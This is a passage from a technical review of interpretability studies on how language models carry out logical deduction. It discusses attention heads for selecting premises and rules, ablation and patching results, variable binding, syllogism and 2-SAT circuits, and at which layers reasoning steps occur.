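Their experiments can't separate condition matching from stopping, because the same kind of change, to the rules' conditions, defines both. In the worked pair above, the model has to check whether B alone satisfies a rule to know whether to close the bracket after B. The heads that "match conditions" are therefore the same ones that "stop", and they cannot come both first and last. The layers reported for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the last stage is really premise selection. Its main heads are in layers 18 and 30, compared with layers 17 and 28 for rule selection, and the strongest links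 for condition matching lead to layer 19.

The model chooses the premise, the bracket and the rule number at different positions in the text, and it makes a separate pass through all its layers for each. A rule-selection head in layer 17 acts after a premise-selection head in layer 30 because the model writes the rule number later. A head's layer therefore shows how much processing comes before a choice within its own pass, not the order in which the model makes the choices.

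### The same choices in plainer language

The heads might be specific to the notation, so Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the proofs in two more natural styles. In one, for example, a step states that the known facts are O, M, J and F, and that applying rule 2 to the premise O gives U. They then ranked the heads again for each style in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

At least three of the top five heads stayed the same for all ten groups in Llama-3.1-8B and for seven groups in Qwen3-8B. Agreement was strongest for premise and rule selection, where usually 80% to 100% of the heads were the same even among the top 27. For most kinds of reading, the overlap fell to between 40% and 70% as the list grew longer. This fits the finding that many heads contribute to reading, since small differences in score can then change the ranking. The heads that respond to the order of search were the least stable.

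The new styles change the wording, but each still lists the known facts and then names the premise, the rule and the conclusion in that order. The heads are therefore not tied to symbols such as the arrow. Nguyen and colleagues point out, however, that the comparison doesn't cover every way of writing out a proof. A model that reasons in free text may name the rule before the premise, or name neither.

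### What happens without these heads

Patching tests one choice at a time. To measure how much the heads matter for whole proofs, Nguyen and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero at every position in the prompt and the generated text. For each of the three choices, they zeroed the top five reading heads and the top five decision heads, or eight of each in Phi-4. The heads zeroed for each choice make up about 1% of a model's heads, and the three sets together make up about 3%.

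For comparison, they removed a random 3% of heads and averaged the results over three draws. They also removed random heads from the same layers as the reasoning heads, in case damage to those layers would harm any task. On their own synthetic problems, removing any one of the reasoning sets did more damage than removing the random 3%, even though the random set had three times as many heads. The table gives the percentage of correct steps after each removal, for prompts with seven solved examples.

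| Heads removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule selection | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| Premise selection | 25.4 | 42.3 | 15.5 | 36.3 |
| Condition matching and stopping | 1.2 | 32.6 | 6.2 | 60.5 |
| All three sets | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Without the rule-selection heads, the models almost never take a correct step. Losing the premise-selection heads does less harm, perhaps because premises are easier to replace. If a model picks M instead of O and then finds the right rule for M, the step is still valid, but a wrong rule number makes the step wrong whatever the premise was. The third set of heads matters a great deal in Llama-3.1-8B but much less in Phi-4.

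A model could also fail because it can no longer write in the required format, so Nguyen and colleagues checked whether every line still fitted the template, regardless of the letters and numbers in it. With all three sets of heads removed, 89.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs on the synthetic problems passed, as did all of the outputs from Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. These models' outputs still looked like proofs but contained almost no correct steps. Only 8.8% of Qwen3-4B's outputs kept the format, possibly because some of its heads serve both the format and the reasoning.

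One of Phi-4's proofs shows what the model can still do without its reasoning heads. The problem, from ProntoQA, states that Rex is a jompus and asks whether he is large. The intact model found the two rules about jompuses, numbers 5 and 6, and continued through rules 7 to 13 to the correct answer. Without the reasoning heads, the model also started from "jompus" and applied two rules to each new creature, but it counted upward from rule 1, which is about numpuses and so doesn't apply. It then invented creatures called "pmpus" and "lmpus", and finished by answering a question that wasn't in the problem. It still copied the name of each new creature into the list of known facts, which Nguyen and colleagues take as a sign that updating the list is a separate operation that survived. But the operation survived only in part, because the model left out other conclusions, such as that Rex is dull,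 whereas the intact model listed conclusions of this kind too.

The heads were identified using synthetic problems written with single letters, but removing them also damaged reasoning on ProntoQA and ProofWriter. The scores below with no heads removed come from the team's two earlier papers, which used the same notation, but their prompts may differ in detail.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 |
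|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA, intact model | 89.0% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| ProntoQA, all three sets removed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.0% |
| Outputs that keep the format | 100% | 15.8% | 99.8% |
| ProofWriter, intact model | 68.7% | 78.7% | 76.3% |
| ProofWriter, all three sets removed | 33.3% | 34.2% | 41.0% |
| Outputs that keep the format | 94.2% | 44.0% | 99.7% |

These scores count only the final answer. Guessing would score about 50% on ProntoQA, which has two possible answers, and about 33% on ProofWriter, which has three, so the ProofWriter scores are close to guessing. On ProntoQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored zero because it kept writing steps until it reached the length limit and never gave an answer. None of the five kinds of change targets ending the proof, so it isn't clear whether the removed heads control when the model stops or whether the model never reached a conclusion that would let it stop.

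The claim that models still produce the right format but fail at the reasoning holds for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 on all three sets of problems, and for Qwen3-8B only on the synthetic ones. When most of a model's outputs no longer have the right format, a low score can't show that the model has specifically lost the ability to reason.

Nguyen and colleagues also caution that some of the damage may come from setting the outputs to zero. In Dutta and colleagues' first experiments with Llama-2 7B, zeroing disrupted the model so badly that they replaced each head's output with an average instead. The random controls partly address this concern, because zeroing random heads did much less harm. But zeroing a head with a large output may do more damage than zeroing a random head, even if later layers depend only on its average output. Replacing the same heads' outputs with their averages would help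 show whether this explains the damage.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran the test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Removing one of the three sets of reasoning heads did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing all three sets did substantially more, though the effect was small compared with the collapse on the logic problems. The heads are therefore not used only for deduction. Finding the passage that matches a given word, or copying a label, is useful for many tasks, and a multiple-choice exam also requires the model to connect an answer with its letter.

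## How a selected rule is applied to produce a conclusion

Once a model has written `F(KB['O'], Rule2) =>` in Nguyen and colleagues' notation, it only has to find rule 2 in the prompt and copy the letter after "then". Maltoni and Ferrara's two-layer network also applies a rule by copying its last letter.

Copying is enough when the output is a stated conclusion. It isn't enough when the output is a truth value. Suppose that A is true and B is false:

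| Rule | Is C established? | Fact that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| A or B implies C | yes | A is true |
| A and B implies C | no | B is false |

A head that copies the conclusion writes C in both rows. The verdict on C differs, although the facts are the same. A head that always copied A's value would get the second row wrong, and one that always copied B's value would get the first row wrong. (The verdict in the second row is "undetermined" in *A Implies B* and "false" in Chen and colleagues' task, which defines C as equal to "A and B".)

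*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) points out that to judge a statement whose parts are joined by "and" or "or", a model has to identify whether each part is true, interpret the operator, and apply it. But applying the operator need not be a separate calculation. The model could look for a true part under "or" and a false part under "and", and base its answer on whether it finds one. The operator would then determine which fact to look for, and the remaining step would again be close to copying. Hong and colleagues' three-layer network does a similar search when producing the first letter of its proof.

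### Tying each variable to its value

To apply a rule to the facts "A is true" and "B is false", a model has to keep track of which value belongs to A and which to B. This is called binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied it in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, using descriptions such as "a green square and a blue circle". They found that models attach matching vectors, called binding IDs, to an entity and its attribute. In a list of facts, A and "true" would share one ID, and B and "false" another. The mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families.

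A variable usually comes before its value. In "A is true", for example, the vector at A cannot contain "true" because the model has not read that word yet. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) explains that the vector can still contain an address that the model later associates with "true". A's position may therefore play a part in the lookup even if a probe fails to find the value there.

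The address a model uses to look up a value seems to depend partly on order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that a subspace of the activations mainly encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear, and that this subspace affects which attribute the model retrieves. On this account, the model locates A in the first fact and then retrieves that fact's value.

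Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that order is only part of the explanation. One of their prompts says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In a second prompt, Ann is the second person in the list and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the second prompt into the first. Three possible mechanisms predict different answers:

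| Mechanism | What the copied vector specifies | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second group | jam |
| Lexical | the group containing Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | the word "pie" itself | pie |

The researchers found all three mechanisms. With 20 groups in the prompt, Gemma-2-2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. For the middle groups, position accounted for only about 20% of its answers, and many of the others came from neighboring groups. The lexical mechanism helped most when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism helped most when it was the first. This fits the causal mask, which stops the model from copying a later word back to an earlier position.

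To distinguish the reflexive mechanism from the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the test with an answer, "cod", that did not occur in the first prompt. When they copied the vector at the same layer as before, the model did not answer "cod", so the vector held a pointer to a word in the prompt. When they copied it one layer later, the model did answer "cod", so by then the vector held the word itself.

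A formula that combined the three mechanisms predicted Gemma-2-2B's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only position scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming every group was equally likely. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

Later papers support and extend this account. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also found that the positional mechanism in Gemma-2-2B works at the ends of a list but degrades in the middle. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) located the order-based and lexical signals in the parts of the query and key vectors that attention heads compare. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) looked at people with more than one attribute, such as a hometown and a current residence, and found a subspace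 divided into cells, where the cell determines which attribute the model predicts. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) covers bindings that change, but only a single swap between boxes.

The prompts in *A Implies B* list just three facts, and earlier studies found that position explains models' behavior well for two or three groups. Position should be less reliable when the list is long. But these results may not apply exactly to truth values, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a different word for every item. A list of facts repeats "true" and "false" many times, so a pointer to the word "true" would not identify one particular fact. In propositional problems, Chen and colleagues found heads that attend from the expression or the question back to the truth values, and they regard this as the counterpart of binding IDs.

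### Heads that respond to "and" and "or"

To find the heads in Gemma-2-27B that respond to the operator, Hong and colleagues changed only the operator in each prompt, from "or" to "and" or the reverse. They always made one condition true and the other false, so the response to each prompt has only one correct first token, the letter of the fact that settles the question. In the table at the start of this section, that letter is A for "or" and B for "and".

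They patched the output of each head from the question onward and measured the logit difference between A and B. Many of the heads that affected this difference were rule-moving or decision heads. Two others, (23,13) and (23,31), attend to the relevant facts, the queried rule, and the word "and" or "or" whenever the rule contains one. (Head (23,13) in Gemma-2-9B, discussed earlier, is a different head.) Path patching showed that (23,13) and (23,31) have the strongest direct effect on the decision heads.

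Heads (20,16) and (22,13) have strong direct effects on heads (23,13) and (23,31). The earlier two also attend to the rule's operator, but they don't consistently attend to the correct fact. Hong and colleagues suggest that they mainly pass the operator's identity to the later heads.

This is good evidence that the operator affects the choice of fact through a few heads. It doesn't show how the model computes the truth value of C, because the output in this experiment is the letter of a premise. Also, one condition is always true and the other false, so "or" always succeeds and "and" always fails. The experiment therefore never tests a successful "and", where the model has to check that both conditions are true.

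In the three-layer network that Hong and colleagues trained from scratch, a probe can read the operator after the first layer with over 95% accuracy. Once the network has written out its proof, a probe can predict the final truth value after the second layer with 100% accuracy. By then, the proof already names the fact that determines the answer, so the network has little left to do to apply the operator and produce the truth value.

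### Reaching a conclusion by suppressing the wrong term

Syllogisms offer a more detailed account of how a model produces a conclusion, though not a truth value. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Syllogistic Reasoning in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, an earlier version of *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 Medium completes arguments like this one:

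```
All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are
```

The right answer is C, and its main competitor is B, the middle term, which occurs in both premises. The researchers therefore measured the logit of C minus the logit of B. They chose GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) because accuracy rose sharply from the smallest GPT-2 to this one.

The model initially leans toward the wrong answer, B. The prompt ends in "all A are", and B follows these words in the first premise, so several early heads promote it. These heads behave like induction heads, except that they match more than one token.

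To find out what corrects this, Kim and colleagues replaced the second B with a new letter, giving "All A are B. All D are C." The premises no longer connect, so C doesn't follow. Patching between the two prompts identified head (11,10), which acts at the position of C in the second premise and attends most strongly to the B just before it. Path patching showed that this head depends on four induction heads in layers 5 to 7, which act at the second B and pick up information about the first B.

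The weights of head (11,10) show that it lowers the logit of whichever letter it attends to, for all 26 letters of the alphabet. It therefore adds evidence against B to the vector at C, where later heads can use it.

The researchers then replaced all the letters in the prompt to find the heads that carry the terms to the end, and identified nine of these "mover heads". Heads (14,14), (15,14) and (18,12) attend to C and copy it. Head (19,1) attends to A and B and suppresses them. The other five copy terms other than C, which works against the right answer. In the later layers, the balance shifts from B to C.

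Kim and colleagues describe the mechanism as internal error correction, but the mechanism may work only because the problem is so small. With three letters and no distractors, suppressing B leaves C as the obvious answer. If the prompt also contained "All D are E", suppressing B would not make C more likely than E, and a metric that compares only B and C would not reveal that the model had wrongly answered E.

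To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the outputs of its heads with averages, one after another, and the logit difference fell steadily. When they did this to all the other heads instead, the circuit restored the model's full performance. They reported these results as curves, without percentages. The circuit remained necessary and sufficient when they used numbers instead of letters or wrote "each" instead of "all".

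They also tested the circuit on all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid unconditionally. They concluded that it is necessary and sufficient wherever the model's accuracy is at least 60%, which covers four forms. Grouping the results by whether the syllogism contains a negative statement ("no" or "some … are not") gives a clearer pattern:

| Forms of syllogism | Model's accuracy | Circuit necessary | Circuit sufficient |
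|---|---|---|---|
| 5 without a negative statement | 43–84% | 5 | 5 |
| 10 with a negative statement | 4–59% | 5 | 0 |

The circuit is sufficient for every form without a negative statement, including one on which the model scored only 43%, but for no form that has one. It seems to carry a term from one affirmative premise to the next rather than apply rules in general. The prompt also supplies all of the conclusion except its last term, so the model doesn't have to choose between "all", "some" and "no".

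Similar suppression appeared in other models, including Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Qwen 2.5, the suppressing head acted at the last token instead. The circuit was also necessary for syllogisms with everyday words, but it was not sufficient when the premises contradicted common knowledge.

### Evaluating a formula by trying every assignment

A small transformer trained on a different logic problem provides the clearest example of a network that computes truth values. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, trained it on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins two conditions with "or", and the whole formula is true only if every clause is true. Here is one with two clauses:

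(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)

The task is to determine whether any assignment of truth values makes the formula true. Setting x₀ to true and both x₁ and x₂ to false does. No variable has a value at the start, so this isn't deduction from given facts, but a network still has to apply "or" within each clause and "and" across clauses to check an assignment.

The experiment used formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables. The network had two layers, with 512 hidden neurons in each MLP, and reached 99.76% accuracy on new formulas.

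The first layer parses the formula. At the second condition of each clause, its attention head reads both conditions, so this position holds the whole clause. The second layer's heads read mainly from these positions. The second layer's MLP then evaluates the formula at the final token, where only 34 of its 512 hidden neurons noticeably affect the answer. Each of the 34 tends to activate when the formula is true under certain assignments. Five variables have 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, and the neurons cover them with some overlap. All 34 raise the logit of "satisfiable", and a high activation in any one is enough to force that answer, so the output layer acts like an "or" over the neurons.

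Palumbo and colleagues tested each part of this account separately. They could read every clause correctly from the first layer's output. When they replaced that output with a standard vector for each clause, the network's answer changed on about 4% of formulas. Treating the output layer as an "or" gave the wrong answer on less than 0.5%.

The neurons were harder to describe. The simplest description is that a neuron is active if the formula is true under at least one assignment in a certain set. But some assignments make a neuron less active, so the researchers also fitted decision trees, which can express more complicated conditions. The table compares the error rates of the two descriptions, given as upper confidence limits.

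| Error rate | Simple description | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about at least one of the 34 neurons | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Answer changes when the predictions replace the real neurons | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| The same, without amplifying the active neurons | 13.5% | 24.9% |

The decision trees predict the neurons better than the simple description does, but they are worse at reproducing the answers. One active neuron is enough for the answer "satisfiable", so a description can be wrong about several neurons and still give the right answer. The low error rates in the second row also depend on setting the active neurons to an artificially high value. The account shows which neurons evaluate the formula and roughly what they respond to, but not how the weights turn ten clauses into that response.

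The network could have solved the problem by chaining rules, because a 2-SAT formula can be rewritten as a set of rules with one condition each. For example, the clause "x₀ or x₁" is equivalent to the rule "if not x₀, then x₁". Trying every assignment is practical for five variables, but 20 variables have more than a million assignments. A network that learns to try every assignment on short formulas has therefore not learned a method that would work on long ones.

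### What the MLPs contribute

The 2-SAT network resembles a general construction in *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), which shows that a single MLP can compute any Boolean function. For a function of m variables, the MLP has 2ᵐ hidden neurons, each of which activates for a different assignment of truth values to the variables. The output layer returns true if the function is true for the active neuron's assignment.

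"And" and "or" need far fewer neurons. Let a and b be 1 if A and B are true and 0 if they are false, and let o be 1 for "or" and 0 for "and". Two hidden neurons are then enough:

C = ReLU(a + b + o − 1) − ReLU(a + b + o − 2),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If A is true and B is false, the result is 1 − 0 = 1 for "or" and 0 − 0 = 0 for "and". So if attention heads brought both truth values and the operator to one position, an MLP there could easily do the rest. Researchers can also build MLPs to be readable from the start, as in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026).

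None of the studies of pretrained models covered here shows an MLP applying "and" or "or" to facts in the prompt, but most didn't look for one. Nguyen and colleagues scored only attention heads, and Kim and colleagues patched attention heads and the residual stream.

The small effects of the MLPs in *A Implies B* don't rule out that MLPs help apply the rule. Hong and colleagues measured those effects by changing the question, and the output was the letter of a premise, so an MLP that computes the truth value of C could easily score close to zero. Their search for components that respond to "and" and "or" covered only attention heads, and their test of the 13 heads in Gemma-2-9B left all the MLPs running.

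Chen and colleagues' task is better suited to the question because the model has to answer "True" or "False" immediately. They removed the MLPs' contribution layer by layer, which shows where the MLPs matter but not what they compute. Among the limitations, they say the MLPs might encode the facts, carry out the Boolean operation, or combine the values at the answer position.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) comes closer to the operation itself. The study fine-tuned GPT-2 small on short expressions that combine two truth values with "and" or "or" and may negate the parts or the whole. It then searched each layer for subspaces that hold intermediate results, such as the value of one part. At layer 10, a combination of several possible procedures described the model's computation more faithfully than any single procedure. This kind of search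 can locate a value but doesn't identify the neurons that compute it.

Researchers have identified what MLPs do in other tasks. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that GPT-J, a pretrained six-billion-parameter model, adds two numbers mainly with the MLPs at the last token. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found small sets of MLP neurons that carry out one step of a two-hop question, such as going from a city to its state. Altering these neurons changed the model's answer. This step recalls a fact from training, whereas applying "and" or "or" combines values given in the prompt. The same method could still be used to look for neurons that combine those values.

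Pretrained models may not need MLP neurons to apply "and" and "or". Hong and colleagues' three-layer network has no MLPs and applies both operators with attention alone, at least in short problems where it writes out a proof. To test whether pretrained models also use only attention for this, researchers could ask Gemma-2-27B directly for the truth value of C, switch the operator, and patch both the MLPs and the attention heads.

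## Where the steps occur across layers and token positions

An attention head or MLP can apply a rule only after earlier layers have brought the facts to its position, so the depth at which each step happens gives some evidence of how a model reasons. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure this depth in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*. They gave LLaMA-7B problems from ProofWriter that needed at most one hop, and recorded how strongly the last token attended to each statement. They then used a simple classifier to predict from these attention weights which statements the proof needed and where each one appeared in it.

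The researchers first removed 13 of the model's 32 layers, which it did not need for this task. In the remaining layers, predictions of which statements were needed stopped improving after layer 2, while predictions of where those statements belonged in the proof improved until the middle layers. The researchers concluded that the model picks out the useful statements almost at once and then works out the reasoning step.

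The evidence for such early selection is weak. On a scale where 0 matches an untrained network and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 45 when the prompt had 4 statements but only 9 when it had 24. The model still answered 86% of the 24-statement problems correctly. The scores may level off at layer 2 because averaged attention contains little information about selection at any layer, rather than because selection is finished. Hou and colleagues also used only GPT-2 to test whether the relevant heads mattered, and they did so on a different task, finding the k-th smallest number in a list.

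### Eleven laws in two prompt orders

Chen and colleagues intervened on the models directly. They studied Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using prompts like these, where "¬" means "not":

```
A is True, B is False, (¬A or ¬B) is
A is True, B is False, C is A and B, D is True, C or D is
```

The first problem takes one hop. The second counts as two, because it defines C before using it. The model must answer "True" or "False" immediately.

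The dataset has 20,000 pairs of prompts, of which 9,523 are one-hop and 10,477 two-hop. The two prompts in a pair have opposite answers, nearly always because the researchers flipped the facts. Every pair comes in two orders, with either the facts or the expression first.

The expressions illustrate 11 laws of propositional logic: identity, domination, idempotence, double negation, excluded middle, contradiction, commutativity, associativity, distributivity, De Morgan's laws and absorption. Chen and colleagues call these rules, but the model only has to evaluate one expression. It doesn't have to choose between "if … then" rules or know the law behind the expression. Qwen3-14B got only 54% of the contradiction problems right when the facts came first, even though "A and ¬A" is false whatever A is. It got all the De Morgan problems right. Some of the two-hop problems don't need two hops. In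 the second prompt above, for example, D is true, so "C or D" is true whatever C is.

The analysis covers only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly:

| Model | Facts first: accuracy | Facts first: both correct | Expression first: accuracy | Expression first: both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 76.6% | 74.4% | 52.8% |
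| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 38.4% | 60.3% | 37.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1% | 35.1% | 66.7% | 40.0% |

When the facts come first, about 75% of the pairs remain for the Qwen models but only 35% to 40% for Llama and Mistral. The results describe successful reasoning, but for Llama and Mistral many of the remaining pairs may be lucky guesses, since random guessing would get both prompts right 25% of the time.

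### A measure based on probabilities

Chen and colleagues measure the model's preference between the two answers with a probability difference,

PD = p(True) − p(False),

where the two probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. They reverse the sign when the correct answer is "False", so that 1 means full confidence in the right answer and −1 full confidence in the wrong one. The effect of an intervention is the change in this number:

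dPD = PD after the intervention − PD before it.

A positive dPD after patching clean activations into a corrupted run means that the patch moved the model toward the clean prompt's answer. A negative dPD after ablating part of the model on a clean prompt means that the ablation reduced the model's support for the right answer.

PD is a compressed version of the logit difference used in most of the studies described above. If LD is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", then

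PD = tanh(LD / 2).

Raising the logit difference by 0.5 changes PD by 0.22 when the starting value is −1, but by only 0.003 when it is −6.

### Facts, expression, question

Chen and colleagues divided the prompt into facts, expression and question to find out when the model processes each part. They replaced the MLP outputs throughout one part with the average MLP output over the whole prompt, one layer at a time. They did the same with the attention outputs, and with both together.

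The facts were most sensitive in early layers, the expression in middle layers, and the question in middle to late layers. The first version of the paper gives approximate layers for Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, based on setting the MLP outputs to zero for a small set of one-hop prompts. The facts mattered most in layers 0 to 8 and the expression in layers 10 to 16. Sensitivity at the question peaked at layers 24, 30 and 33, with a smaller peak at layer 13. The broad order was the same in the larger experiment for all four models, for one and two hops, and for both prompt orders.

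Text order alone can't explain this, because the expression still peaks in the middle layers when it comes before the facts. But the peak can't reflect the same computation in both orders. When the expression comes first, the causal mask prevents its positions from attending to the facts, so the model can interpret the expression at those positions but can't evaluate it.

The early and last layers are also less informative than the middle ones. If an early MLP fails at the word "True", the model may no longer recognize the word, which would harm any procedure. In the last layer, changes at the facts can't affect the answer because no later layer could carry them to the final token. The pattern also doesn't separate the two hops, so finding it in two-hop problems doesn't show that the model works out C before it evaluates "C or D".

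### Information gathers where a segment ends

Chen and colleagues next traced how information moves between tokens by restoring the clean residual stream at one position and one layer at a time. In one pair of prompts, the clean prompt is the first example above, whose answer is "True", and the corrupted prompt says that B is true, which makes the answer "False". In the early layers, restoring the residual stream at B's truth value brought back the answer "True". The effect moved to the closing parenthesis of the expression in the middle layers and to the final "is" in the late layers. Restoring the stream at the other tokens in each segment had almost no effect.

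The same route appears on average in all four models when the facts come first. Chen and colleagues call the tokens along it boundary tokens, because each one ends a fact, the expression or the question. The causal mask probably explains the route. The closing parenthesis is the first position with access to the whole expression, so it is the earliest place where a model can combine all of it with the facts.

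With this method, the route has to begin at the flipped fact and end at the final position, because the two prompts differ only at that fact before the first layer, and only the final position affects the answer after the last layer. The experiment's main finding is that the route also passes through the end of the expression.

Where the information gathers depends on the order of the prompt. When the expression comes before the facts, its last token can't carry any information about them, so the information doesn't stop there. The truth values remain the main carriers in the middle layers, and the final token takes over later.

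A smaller effect appears in the middle layers, where influence passes from a truth value to other tokens that refer to the same variable. It is strongest in two-hop problems that put the expression first, where it peaks at a dPD of about 0.41 in Qwen3-14B and 0.15 in Qwen3-8B. Chen and colleagues call this effect universal across their models, but also report that it is weaker in Llama and negligible in Mistral.

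### Facts stay in use on harder problems

By the late layers, most of the information about the facts has reached the final token, but restoring the original truth values at their own token positions still affects the answer. The effect is larger in two-hop problems than in one-hop problems. The model evidently keeps reading from the facts, which Chen and colleagues call fact retrospection.

To see whether the effect of restoring the truth values in the late layers depends on difficulty, they grouped the problems by law and number of hops. A group's difficulty is the model's average error rate on it, relative to other groups with the same number of hops. For each group, they averaged the dPD from this restoration. Across the eight combinations of model and prompt order, the mean correlation between difficulty and this late effect was 0.449. A permutation test gave p = 0.0004, so shuffled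 data would produce a correlation at least this strong about four times in 10,000.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the cause has not been established. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model retains the facts when it can't compress them into a single route to the answer. Alternatively, the model might finish its computation later on hard problems.

Part of the correlation could come from using PD, which is most sensitive when confidence is low. Models are probably less confident on laws they often get wrong, even in the pairs they get right, so the same change in logits would produce a larger dPD on the harder problems. Repeating the analysis with logit differences would show how much of the correlation remains.

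### Splitting, transmission and fact-retrieval heads

Chen and colleagues looked for the attention heads behind these patterns. They first replaced each head's output with its average over many prompts and kept the heads whose loss did the most harm. They then sorted these heads into three roles by where they attend:

- Splitting heads attend to commas, which separate the statements. They are most common in early layers.
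- Transmission heads attend within a statement or expression and carry its content toward its last token. They are most common in middle layers.
- Fact-retrieval heads attend from the expression or the question back to the words "True" and "False". They are most common from the middle layers into the late ones.

The sorting method scores each head for each role and assigns it the role with the highest score. The fact-retrieval score, for instance, rises with the share of attention that a head gives to the facts and falls with the share that it gives to commas. In Qwen3-8B, the method labels 370 of the 1,152 heads when the facts come first: 66 splitting, 129 transmission and 175 fact-retrieval heads. When the expression comes first, the number of splitting heads rises to 116.

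All four models have heads with all three labels. This is weak evidence that they share a mechanism, because the procedure gives every selected head one of the three labels, even when the label fits poorly.

The ablations are a stronger test. The table shows the mean dPD in Qwen3-14B when the facts come first, after the researchers averaged out the top *k* heads of a role. The random heads are drawn from heads without a role.

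| *k* | Fact-retrieval | Transmission | Splitting | All three roles | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.09 | −0.39 | +0.02 |
| 16 | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | −0.53 | +0.03 |
| 32 | −0.58 | −0.51 | −0.21 | −0.62 | +0.05 |
| 64 | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.39 | −0.81 | +0.04 |

Removing 64 fact-retrieval heads eliminated most of the model's preference for the right answer, while removing random heads did no harm. Removing the top 64 heads from all three roles lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 53.0%, close to chance.

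Chen and colleagues report that in the Qwen models, fact-retrieval heads matter at least as much as transmission heads, and splitting heads matter least. Splitting heads do matter least here at every *k*, the number of heads removed. But transmission heads matter more than fact-retrieval heads when *k* is 8 or 16, so the ranking of those two depends on *k*.

The selection method also partly guarantees the contrast with random heads, because the researchers chose the labeled heads for the harm caused by removing them and drew the random heads from the rest. The experiment confirms on new prompts that the chosen heads matter, but it doesn't show that they matter because they split, transmit or retrieve. A better test of these roles would change what a head attends to, for instance by stopping a fact-retrieval head from attending to one truth value.

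### Clean separation in Qwen3, but not in Llama or Mistral

The roles separate cleanly only in the Qwen models. In Llama-3.1-8B, when the facts came first in the prompt, removing eight heads lowered accuracy from 60.2% to about 55%, and removing 64 lowered it no further. The results differed little between the roles. Llama's accuracy had little room to fall from 60.2%, which is a surprisingly low starting score for an analysis meant to use only problems that the model gets right.

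Mistral-7B scored 99.4% when the facts came first, and removing eight heads could lower its score to below 50%. Removing random heads also did severe damage, so we can't infer much about the heads' roles from the drop. Chen and colleagues describe Mistral as globally sensitive.

With the facts first, Llama repeatedly scored 55.2% after ablation and Mistral 41.2%, whichever heads were removed. A model that gives the same answer to every problem would produce this pattern, because its score would equal the share of problems with that answer. If Llama and Mistral did this, their answers no longer depended on the prompt, and the results can't show which step each group of heads performs.

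Mistral's fragility is compatible with the small circuit that *A Implies B* reports for Mistral-7B. That experiment replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their outputs on a prompt with a different question, which preserved normal activity for the task. Replacing a head's output with an average over many prompts, by contrast, can remove information needed for every prompt.

The models also differ in where they hold the information. In the Qwen models, the truth values have strong effects of their own. In Llama, the final token dominates them in both prompt orders, and Mistral falls in between. Chen and colleagues suspect that all four models use the same mechanism, and that models with spare capacity implement it more cleanly. But with three model families and one task, they can't separate capacity from other differences in architecture and training.

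### The order of the steps in different studies

Layer numbers are hard to compare across networks, so the table gives relative depth, the percentage of a network's layers that come before a given layer.

| Study and model | What the researchers measured | Order and relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | where in the prompt the MLPs matter | facts 0–22%, expression 28–44%, question mainly 67–92% |
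| *A Implies B*, Gemma-2-9B | functions of heads before the first written token | find the rule 45–55%, move it 48–57%, look up facts 57–62%, choose a letter 67–71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | heads that affect written choices | read facts and rules 31–38%, choose premises and rules 53–94% |
| Hou and colleagues, LLaMA-7B after pruning | what attention from the last token reveals | useful statements by 5%, reasoning step in the middle layers |
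| Brinkmann and colleagues, six-layer network | hops toward the root of a tree | copy edges 0%, one hop per layer 17–83% |

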